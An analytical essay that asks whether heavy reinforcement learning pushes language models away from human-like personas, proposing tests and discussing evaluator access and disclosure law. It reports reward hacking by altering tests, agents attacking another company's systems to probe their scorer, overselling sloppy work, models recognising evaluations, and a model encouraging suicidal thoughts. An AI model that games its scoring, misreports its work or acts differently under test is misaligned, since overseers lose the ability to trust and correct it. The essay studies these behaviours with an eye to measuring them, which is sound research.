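Strange prose alone should count as only weak evidence that RL has become more than a thin layer. Suppose blind readers' accuracy falls from above 90% to below 60% as RL compute grows a hundredfold, in a run with no reward for readability and no penalty for length. Someone who thinks RL is more than a thin layer might have given that result a 70% chance, but someone who thinks it is still thin could easily have given it 45%, because neutral drift would also make the reasoning harder to read. A researcher who started out 25% confident that RL is more than a thin layer would move only to 34%.

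Reasoning that no longer reads like human reasoning is much stronger evidence if the model needs that wording. To show this, the paraphrase should preserve more than 90% of the benefit of written reasoning at the early checkpoint and less than half at the late one. The test should use problems that the model can't solve without written reasoning and include the controls for the paraphraser's mistakes and for unfamiliar style. The result should also hold for models from two developers. Drift would not produce it, because meaningless habits can be rewritten without losing the benefit. If the combined result has a 40% chance of appearing when reinforcement learning is ceasing to be a thin layer and a 10% chance when it isn't, the same researcher would reach a 57% probability that it is.

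The opposite result would count too, but only in a model that had received as much RL as today's leading models, with nothing rewarding or grading its prose. If that model's reasoning still survived paraphrase almost intact, that would be good evidence for the reasoning claim, even if the text were full of odd words like "marinade".

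## Whether the model's behaviour still follows a human-like persona

A model's behaviour has to be measured separately from its writing, because a model whose reasoning reads oddly can still behave like a recognisable character, and one that writes clearly can be acting only to raise its score. Researchers can now partly track a model's character inside the network, and most of the bad behaviour they have studied closely still looks like that of an unpleasant but human-like character. There is less evidence for agents that work alone on long tasks.

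### What one behaviour implies about others

*The persona selection model* holds that post-training picks one of the many characters a base model can enact. If so, each training example is evidence about which character that is. Marks and colleagues predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the reply should make the assistant more like that character in general, including in traits the example doesn't involve.

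A calculation shows how training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the assistant could be a careful engineer (90% likely at the start), a careless one (9%) or a saboteur (1%), and that on a simple coding task they leave an unexplained security hole 0.1%, 2% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one example containing such a hole, the probabilities become 12%, 23% and 65%. If saboteurs express a wish to harm people in 20% of conversations and the others never do, the chance that the assistant expresses this wish in a conversation rises from 0.2% to 13%, even though the example didn't mention harming anyone.

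If the user instead asks for insecure code, all three characters might comply 90% of the time, so the example would leave their probabilities unchanged. Researchers call this change to the prompt inoculation prompting. As the calculation suggests, models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that requested it, did not become broadly malicious.

A model should also be able to take on a character from a description alone, without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

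Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning only as updating on evidence about a character. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked about a dice problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water. It continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such prompts, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability, as a pure predictor of what users type would. The assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't its own. Perhaps the assistant's character now affects everything the network writes, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own.

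### What reward-seeking would look like instead

The rival view is that strong RL eventually stops selecting among characters. RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to draw on. Networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so their skill at winning can't have come from a persona.

Proponents of the rival view expect that after very heavy RL, the best way to predict a language model's behaviour would be to ask what earns reward, and that its virtues and vices would not add up to a recognisable character. It might be honest on tasks where a checker catches lies, but lie on tasks where a grader rewards confidence. Training it to cheat at one task would make it cheat where cheating earns reward, but would not make it cruel.

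Marks and colleagues give two reasons why human-like personas might persist as post-training grows. First, a pretrained model already has flexible machinery for pursuing the goals of the characters it writes, and reusing that machinery is simpler than building more. Second, developers have mostly trained assistants to do things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. The second reason would weaken if developers trained models on work that no person does, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. They also accept that a massive increase in post-training would give other kinds of agency more chance to form. Their impression was that personas did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. This is some evidence, but it is an informal judgement by people who find the theory useful.

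In an intermediate case, which would be hard to spot, every reply fits some human character, but the model switches between characters in ways that serve the reward. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to play whichever character a given user finds most engaging, even if none of those characters wants to hold anyone's attention. Switching could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. A model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might usually play someone well informed, but switch to someone whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. An evaluator who reads single replies would see only ordinary characters, so tests have to examine when the character changes as well as what it is like.

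### Measuring a character inside the network

At each layer, a network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found activation vectors for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activations brought out the trait. *The persona selection model* stresses that the same vectors account for changes caused by prompts and by training. This is what one would expect if training selects a character much as a prompt does. The vector for malice also breaks down into narrower concepts, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which are active when the model processes pretraining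 text about them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, each play 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 replies. A second model checked whether each reply was in character, and the team discarded those that weren't. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activations for the model's ordinary replies minus the average for the roles it played fully.

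To place a new reply on the axis, a researcher multiplies each of its average activations by the matching number in the axis and adds the products. In a simplified example with three numbers instead of thousands, an axis of (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a score of 7 for a reply at (5, 2, 5) and 3 for one at (5, 9, 0). The lower score means the second reply is less like the assistant. Its 9 doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by 0.

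Lu and colleagues also ran a standard statistical procedure that finds the main way in which the role vectors differ. It gave a similar direction, so the direction is not just a product of how the team defined it. Consultants and reviewers were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the arrangement was nearly the same in all three models.

At least part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. The team took axes from post-trained models, added them to two base models, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions then described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. This is good evidence that the assistant grew out of helpful human characters, as the thin-layer view holds. Post-training seems to have added other associations, such as being an AI.

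Lu and colleagues then staged 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the assistant's range when the model helped with coding and writing, but fell when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation with a distressed user, the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

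The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% in how far the reading moved from the previous one. The drift was therefore mostly a response to what the user had just written. A lasting change caused by RL would have to show up when different checkpoints of a model receive the same messages.

The readings also correlate with the model's conduct. The team used 2,750 role-playing openings to put a model at different points along the axis, and followed each with harmful questions. The further the model had moved from the assistant's end, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis explained 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

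Activation capping tests whether the axis helps cause the behaviour by keeping the model's reading on the axis from falling below a floor. With a floor of 5, the method raises a reading of 3 to 5 and leaves a reading of 6 unchanged. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

Even so, the main directions that separate the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Much of the rest probably reflects subject and wording, but some could come from a process that pursues reward, which the axis might not detect.

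### Why some bad outcomes support the persona account

Models trained to write insecure code can also start expressing a wish to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations after similar training and found a feature, or recurring pattern, that controlled the effect more than any other. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it. The same feature was active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have brought out a villainous persona that the model had already learned in pretraining.

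That work used supervised fine-tuning, so Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL is more relevant here. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering the tests a program has to pass. According to the bibliographic note *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced impulses towards sabotage and a desire for world domination. The training produced less of this wider misbehaviour when the prompts presented the hack as permitted.

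This result favours the persona account even though the outcome was bad. Training rewarded only passing coding tests. If behaviour followed reward, we would expect more cheating on tests, and perhaps on other scored tasks, but would have no particular reason to expect a desire for world domination. The model generalised as if it had learned about a person who cheats without permission, and such people are more likely to have other faults.

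The effect of permission also fits, because permission left the reward unchanged but made cheating much less revealing about character. This effect is weaker evidence than the spread itself, since a model might learn one rule for prompts that permit cheating and another for all other prompts.

A model that moves from a helpful character to a malicious one has drifted between personas, whereas one whose behaviour no character would explain has departed from them. Both can be dangerous, but overseers can use what they know about people to investigate drift. If a model has taken on the character of a cheat, they can check whether it also lies about its work, and researchers can search for the internal features of that character. If it has departed from personas, overseers can infer little about its honesty on one task from its honesty on another unless they know how both were rewarded.

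Some of the unpleasant characters a model plays come from stories about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

Changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data should therefore change the model's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about aligned behaviour reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misalignment made behaviour worse. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

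This is some of the most direct support for the claim that character comes from pretraining, because the experiment changed the pretraining text and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. However, models of this size are a poor guide to how much of the effect would remain after the RL that leading developers now use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's overall alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. The two positions are compatible if the effect keeps fading as the amount of RL increases, which could be tested by measuring the effect at several levels of RL.

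### Evidence from 2026

In Anthropic's recent system cards, scores from automated tests of misalignment fall as the pretrained model gets larger. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. A natural explanation under the persona account is that a stronger base model can portray the intended character more faithfully. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute some of assistants' stranger behaviour to the limits of the underlying network, much as a weak author might fail to write a convincing genius.

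Kaplan cautions, as IT之家 also reports, that models have become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. This could account for the whole trend. For example, if a model scored 2.5 whenever it recognised a test and 3.5 whenever it didn't, a rise in recognition from 31% of tests to 83% would lower its average from 3.19 to 2.67 with no change in character. Scoring only the tests that a model shows no sign of recognising would help, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

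Even if the improvement is real, it is weak evidence that models follow a human-like persona, because the score measures how badly a model behaves, not why. A model that only pursued reward would also do well if the tests resembled tasks on which it had been rewarded for good conduct. The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Kaplan describes RL as the stage that teaches models both to solve problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless, so more of it might strengthen or weaken the intended character, depending on what is rewarded. He also warns that a flawed reward environment can directly lead agents to pursue high scores for their own sake.

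After agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems in July 2026, METR found that they seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how their scorer worked. The rival view roughly predicts this, but a human-like persona could also explain it, since many students want to know how an exam will be marked and a few would break into an office to find out. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the task with the agents playing other personas, and again with no scorer to investigate.

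More ordinary faults are just as ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems do sloppy work and oversell it. It notes that its author probably sees more of these problems because he often gives AIs very difficult or hard-to-check tasks and leaves agents running for a long time. RL would encourage overselling wherever a grader can't tell good work from a confident report, but human contractors also cut corners when nobody can check.

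### Tests that could separate character from reward

The most direct test is whether a model's traits still change together as they do in people. Even *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the space of possible personas is constrained, so that making a character evil in one respect makes it evil in others. If heavy RL removes this constraint, researchers should be able to see those traits begin to change independently.

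An evaluator can use the base model to predict how training on one behaviour will affect others. The evaluator picks 20 behaviours, such as flattering a user, padding an expense claim or skipping a safety check. They give the base model short descriptions of a character who does one of them and record the probability it assigns to the character doing each of the others. They then fine-tune copies of the RL-trained model on one behaviour at a time and measure how much the other 19 change, which gives 380 results to compare with 380 predictions. If the correlation is 0.7 early in an RL run and 0.2 after a hundred times more RL, training on one behaviour no longer affects the others as it would in a human-like character. This test would also supply some of the surprising advance predictions that the critic of the insecure-code result wanted.

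A heavily trained model may be harder to change, which would leave more noise in the results. The evaluator should therefore repeat the fine-tuning to measure this noise. If two repeats correlate at 0.64, even perfect predictions would correlate at only about 0.8 with either of them. A developer might also have trained some of the 20 behaviours separately, for instance by rewarding honest expense claims. That would break the link between traits even if the model still followed a human-like persona, so it is better to test behaviours that training never covered.

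Another test is whether persona measures such as the Assistant Axis predict misconduct as well in long agentic tasks as in conversation. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept the model close to its usual character. If an agent tampered with its tests while its reading stayed normal, that would therefore suggest that something other than the measured persona was driving the behaviour. Researchers should recompute the axis at every checkpoint, because RL may change how the network represents the assistant, which would make readings from an old axis misleading.

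Comparing the correlation between readings and behaviour in conversation with that in agentic tasks can also mislead, because readings probably vary less during coding than in conversations about grief or consciousness. If the correlation is 0.5 in conversation and the readings vary only a third as much in agentic tasks, the correlation there will be about 0.19 even if a given change in the reading has the same effect on behaviour. The evaluator should instead compare the size of that effect, or use steering to produce the same range of readings in both settings.

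The test that bears most directly on the rival view asks whether reward-seeking persists when the model plays different characters. The evaluator assigns a character, gives the model a task with a scorer it could cheat, and records how often it does so. The same characters also face a situation in which they could lie to a user but no score is at stake. These invented results show what each view would predict:

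| Assigned character | Lies when nothing is scored | Cheats the scorer, if conduct follows the persona | Cheats the scorer, if conduct follows reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous auditor | 5% | 8% | 70% |
| Careless intern | 25% | 35% | 72% |
| Con artist | 60% | 75% | 74% |

The unscored lies are an essential control. Without them, a constant rate of cheating might only mean the model had ignored its instructions and stayed in its usual character. If the con artist lies far more often than the auditor but both cheat the scorer equally often, the instructions have worked and the cheating must have another source. Testing a model that hardly ever lies or cheats in any role would reveal little, because its developer may have trained it to stay honest in every role.

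The evaluator should also change the scoring rule. If cheating stops when nothing is scored, and reappears in a different form when a different result is rewarded, the reward explains the behaviour better than the persona does. Tracking persona readings through these changes could expose a model that switches personas to suit its reward, because its readings would jump whenever the scoring rule changed, even though each reply looked normal.

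Pretraining text complicates this test because it already describes earlier AI systems and probably includes more and more accounts of models that cheat on their tests. A base model could therefore learn to play an AI that loves high scores, and it would look reward-driven while still only playing a persona. Assigning a different character should displace this one, though perhaps only partly. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained on older text would show how much these accounts affect the result.

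### What would count as departure

A reasonable threshold would combine the tests of trait spread and assigned characters. The correlation between predicted and observed spread should fall from above 0.6 to below 0.3, after allowing for noise, as RL compute grows a hundredfold in one run. By the end of the run, characters whose rates of unscored lying differ by at least 40 percentage points should differ by less than 10 points in how often they cheat the scorer. When the evaluator changes the scorer, the cheating should change to match. The result should hold for models from two developers, measured before any final training meant to repair the assistant's character.

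The chance of seeing all this might be 45% if RL has become more than a thin layer and 10% if it hasn't. A researcher who began with 25% confidence that it has would then reach 60%. Cheating that stays constant across characters would justify a smaller increase on its own, because RL could teach a model one narrow habit of exploiting scorers and leave the rest of its character intact.

Suppose that, after a large amount of RL, what a model learned in one situation still affected its other behaviour as it would in a person, and its cheating still depended on the character it was assigned. That would be good evidence that the model still follows a human-like persona, even if the persona is a bad one. A model that became cruel, deceitful and vain together after learning to cheat would need urgent attention from its developer, but it would still be behaving as a persona.

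## Who could track these signs and what access they need

Outsiders can take many of these measurements on open models, but for the leading models they mostly depend on what developers publish or agree to show them.

| Sign | Access needed | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|
| RL's share of compute | Training logs, or a published breakdown by stage; public statements allow only rough estimates | Developers; METR has seen compute data at Anthropic; Epoch AI can estimate totals |
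| Gains that loss doesn't explain | The base model's loss and a programming interface to the finished model; a controlled test also needs several base checkpoints and RL runs | Anyone can compare models whose loss is public; only developers can run the controlled test on leading models |
| Problems the base model can't solve | The base checkpoint and the trained model | Anyone, if both are open; otherwise the developer |
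| Distance from the base model | Both sets of weights, plus intermediate RL checkpoints to plot a curve | Anyone, if the files are open; otherwise the developer |
| Reasoning that stops reading like a person's | Full chains of thought from several RL checkpoints | Developers; METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research have read finished models' reasoning by agreement |
| Behaviour that stops following a persona | A programming interface for assigned characters; weights for persona readings; RL checkpoints that the tester can fine-tune for trait spread | Anyone can assign characters; the other tests need open files or the developer's help |

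### What outsiders can do without asking

Anyone can use a programming interface to send prompts to a finished model and collect its replies. This is enough to test whether the model still cheats a scorer after being assigned a character. Studying how the model reasons requires more access, because leading developers usually show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing.

Outsiders can test much more with open weights, provided that the release includes the base model. DeepSeek published both V3's base and R1-Zero, so Mukherjee and colleagues could compare them weight by weight. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 without their bases, so outsiders can't repeat the sampling and distance tests on them. Evaluators can also test open weights without a company's help. METR's *Featured Research* lists its assessments of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen as having "no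 company involvement".

Outsiders have the best access to the models that are least likely to show the signs. For example, the non-profit institute Ai2 trained Olmo 3 and publishes its base model, training data, code and checkpoints from the main stages of training. With these, an outsider could attempt most of the tests in the table. But Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading models and had only a short post-training run, so finding no sign in it would be weak evidence about the leading models.

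### Evaluators that need an invitation

METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute can run deeper tests, but only when a developer gives them access. The institute is a government body but has no legal power to demand access to a model. METR is a non-profit that takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

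METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a useful precedent. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that it probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A checklist takes a developer little effort to answer, and it could easily include questions such as which base model a product uses and whether any reward or grader had access to the chain of thought.

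For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its release, at least for risks from misalignment. The same is true for tracking these signs, because several depend on how a model changed during RL, and by release a developer may have repaired the model's prose or manners.

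An evaluator given access by a company can still disagree with it. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed survey of its own staff.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

In the deepest outside study so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes historical data on the strength of models in pretraining and in RL, measurements of training compute, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

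METR may therefore know more than any other outsider about two of the signs, RL's compute share and the gains that loss doesn't explain. The public learned much less, because Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

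Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But a developer can move compute from pretraining to RL without making total compute grow faster, so the published findings do not show whether RL contributed a great deal or very little.

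Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods but less convincing for a single figure such as RL's share of compute, which competitors could do little with.

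### Embedded evaluators, from pledge to practice

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a more permanent arrangement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published and could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI then made a similar commitment.

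Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists what Anthropic can still redact, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These limits are much narrower than those on the deep-access study, which McCandlish described as separate work that began well before.

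None of the three categories obviously covers base models or RL checkpoints, so the embedded team might be able to run most of the tests in the table. The exception for architecture could still be a problem, because an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is looped can't tell how much of a change in its reasoning to attribute to RL. It is also unclear how much the team could publish about compute. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to make public.

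The same article describes three levels of evaluator. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the top level, so evaluation depends heavily on one team of six. The podcast ChinaTalk has referred to METR's "monopoly on trust".

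Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that work with embedded evaluators had begun. In December, Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but judged that the laboratories were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to protect. The embedded team has the right to publish, but the arrangement has so far produced no public figures on any of these signs.

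### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training time and the computing resources they used, such as the number of operations. The form in the Act's code of practice has a line for total operations. Developers keep this documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, so the public doesn't necessarily see it. One of the Act's recitals counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the same total. RL belongs in that total too, but the form has no separate line for it.

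The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. No evaluator named above has this power. The office could in principle ask for a base checkpoint.

European rules come closest to measuring post-training when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Composer 2.5 would far exceed that threshold by Cursor's figures, but the threshold counts all the added compute without separating out RL.

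California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that explicitly includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Large developers have to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to publish the total or break it down by training stage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also bases its coverage of models on total training compute.

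None of these three laws requires a separate figure for RL. A threshold on total compute may also miss some of the models that matter most. If Kaplan's compute figure includes RL, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, however strongly RL has shaped them.

### A minimum report for each model

A developer could give outsiders most of what they need on a single page. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions two standards that could serve as models for that page, though neither was designed to measure the influence of RL. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

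The entry below is for an invented model with 100 billion active parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. During RL, the model generated 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and learned from half of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | New; earlier RL-trained models wrote 3 trillion of its 20 trillion pretraining tokens |
| Operations | Pretraining 1.2 × 10²⁵; mid-training 6 × 10²³; RL 5 × 10²⁴ |
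| RL's share | 28% of operations, 50% of chip-hours |
| Base model's loss on a shared text | 0.34 bits per byte before mid-training, 0.31 after |
| Capability index after 1%, 10% and 100% of RL, with equal token limits | 140, 151, 155 |
| Newly written tasks with a necessary step that the base model failed 10,000 times and the trained model usually got right | 9 of the 200 the trained model solved |
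| Share of RL's gain recovered by steering the base model | 74% after 1% of RL, 58% at the end |
| Benefit of written reasoning that survives a paraphrase | 94% after 1% of RL, 46% at the end |
| Rewards that affected the reasoning | A small penalty for length; no grader saw the chain of thought |
| Correlation between predicted and observed spread of traits | 0.66 after 1% of RL, 0.52 at the end |
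| Lies when nothing is scored | Auditor 6%, con artist 58% |
| Cheats the scorer | Auditor 15%, con artist 62% |

Generating the RL rollouts takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and learning from them takes 3 × 10²⁴. Training on text written by earlier RL-trained models takes another 10% of all operations, so up to 39% of the training depends on RL in some way. The share of chip-hours assumes the same chip speeds as the earlier example.

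Only the paraphrase result passes its numerical threshold. Capability rose by 11 points and then by 4, but the test required at least 5 each time, and the con artist still cheats far more often than the auditor. The first thing to check would be whether the paraphrasing model had misread the shorthand produced by the developer's length penalty, which a reader would know about only from the line on rewards.

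Most of these tests would cost very little. For example, the developer could look for difficult steps by giving the base model 1,000 attempts at each of 100 steps in 200 tasks. At 500 tokens per attempt, this would use 10 billion tokens and about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 0.01% of the compute for training. The developer would then give the model the full 10,000 attempts at the steps it always failed. The human work of writing new tasks and deciding which steps are necessary would probably cost more than the compute.

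### Objections from developers

Trade secrecy is the most serious obstacle. Even Pachocki, who favours openness, acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that if OpenAI could publish such numbers, they can't be very sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, since OpenAI may have had less to lose than another developer.

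Treating the items separately makes more sense. RL's share of operations reveals little about how the RL works, and a developer could reduce the risk further by reporting a range, such as 25% to 50%. The capability index at three levels of RL is more sensitive because competitors could use it to estimate the return from spending more on RL. A developer could show that curve to an embedded evaluator, who would publish only whether the curve had passed the threshold.

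Evaluators need to agree in advance on the format for reporting estimates, because vague wording can hide important details. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing the estimate with its range would have given readers more information than the public statement did.

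Securities law can also delay disclosure. Mowshowitz expected that Anthropic might have to wait to publish its losses until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing would end. He also mentioned Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue over misleading statements or omissions in the documents for a share offering. If a loss figure was important enough to publish in December, an investor might ask why the company had left it out of those documents. But Anthropic published on 4 December, so the rules evidently didn't forbid it. Reporting on a fixed schedule would help, because the company would no longer have to choose when to release good or bad news.

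Developers are right that many of their figures can't be compared. Two organisations may use the same name for different measures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's capability index differs from Epoch AI's, and guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks. Microsoft's AI chief called his company's access to OpenAI's test text a special case. This is less of a problem for these signs because most of the thresholds concern changes within one developer's training run. A second developer has to find the same pattern, but it can use its own units.

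A harder objection to answer is that a measure stops working once companies have a reason to aim for a particular result. A developer could lower its reported RL share by moving rollouts into pretraining data, reward tidy prose, or train a model on the characters that evaluators use. Models may also help spoil the tests without their developers intending it. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* covered 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake.

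Some ways of distorting these measurements can be guarded against in advance. The line on text written by earlier RL-trained models would reveal recycled rollouts, and checkpoints saved before the final repair stage would show what the model's prose looked like at that point. Evaluators can keep their characters and tasks private and replace them regularly. It would also be wise to keep these measurements separate from any legal limit on development, at least at first, so that companies have less reason to distort them.

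Mowshowitz expects that a less conscientious company than Anthropic could still satisfy a legal duty to publish without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its own policy. The best protection would be an evaluator who can check the published figures against the training logs. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include both risk assessment requirements and embedded evaluators, and the requirements would be much less useful for tracking these signs without the evaluators.
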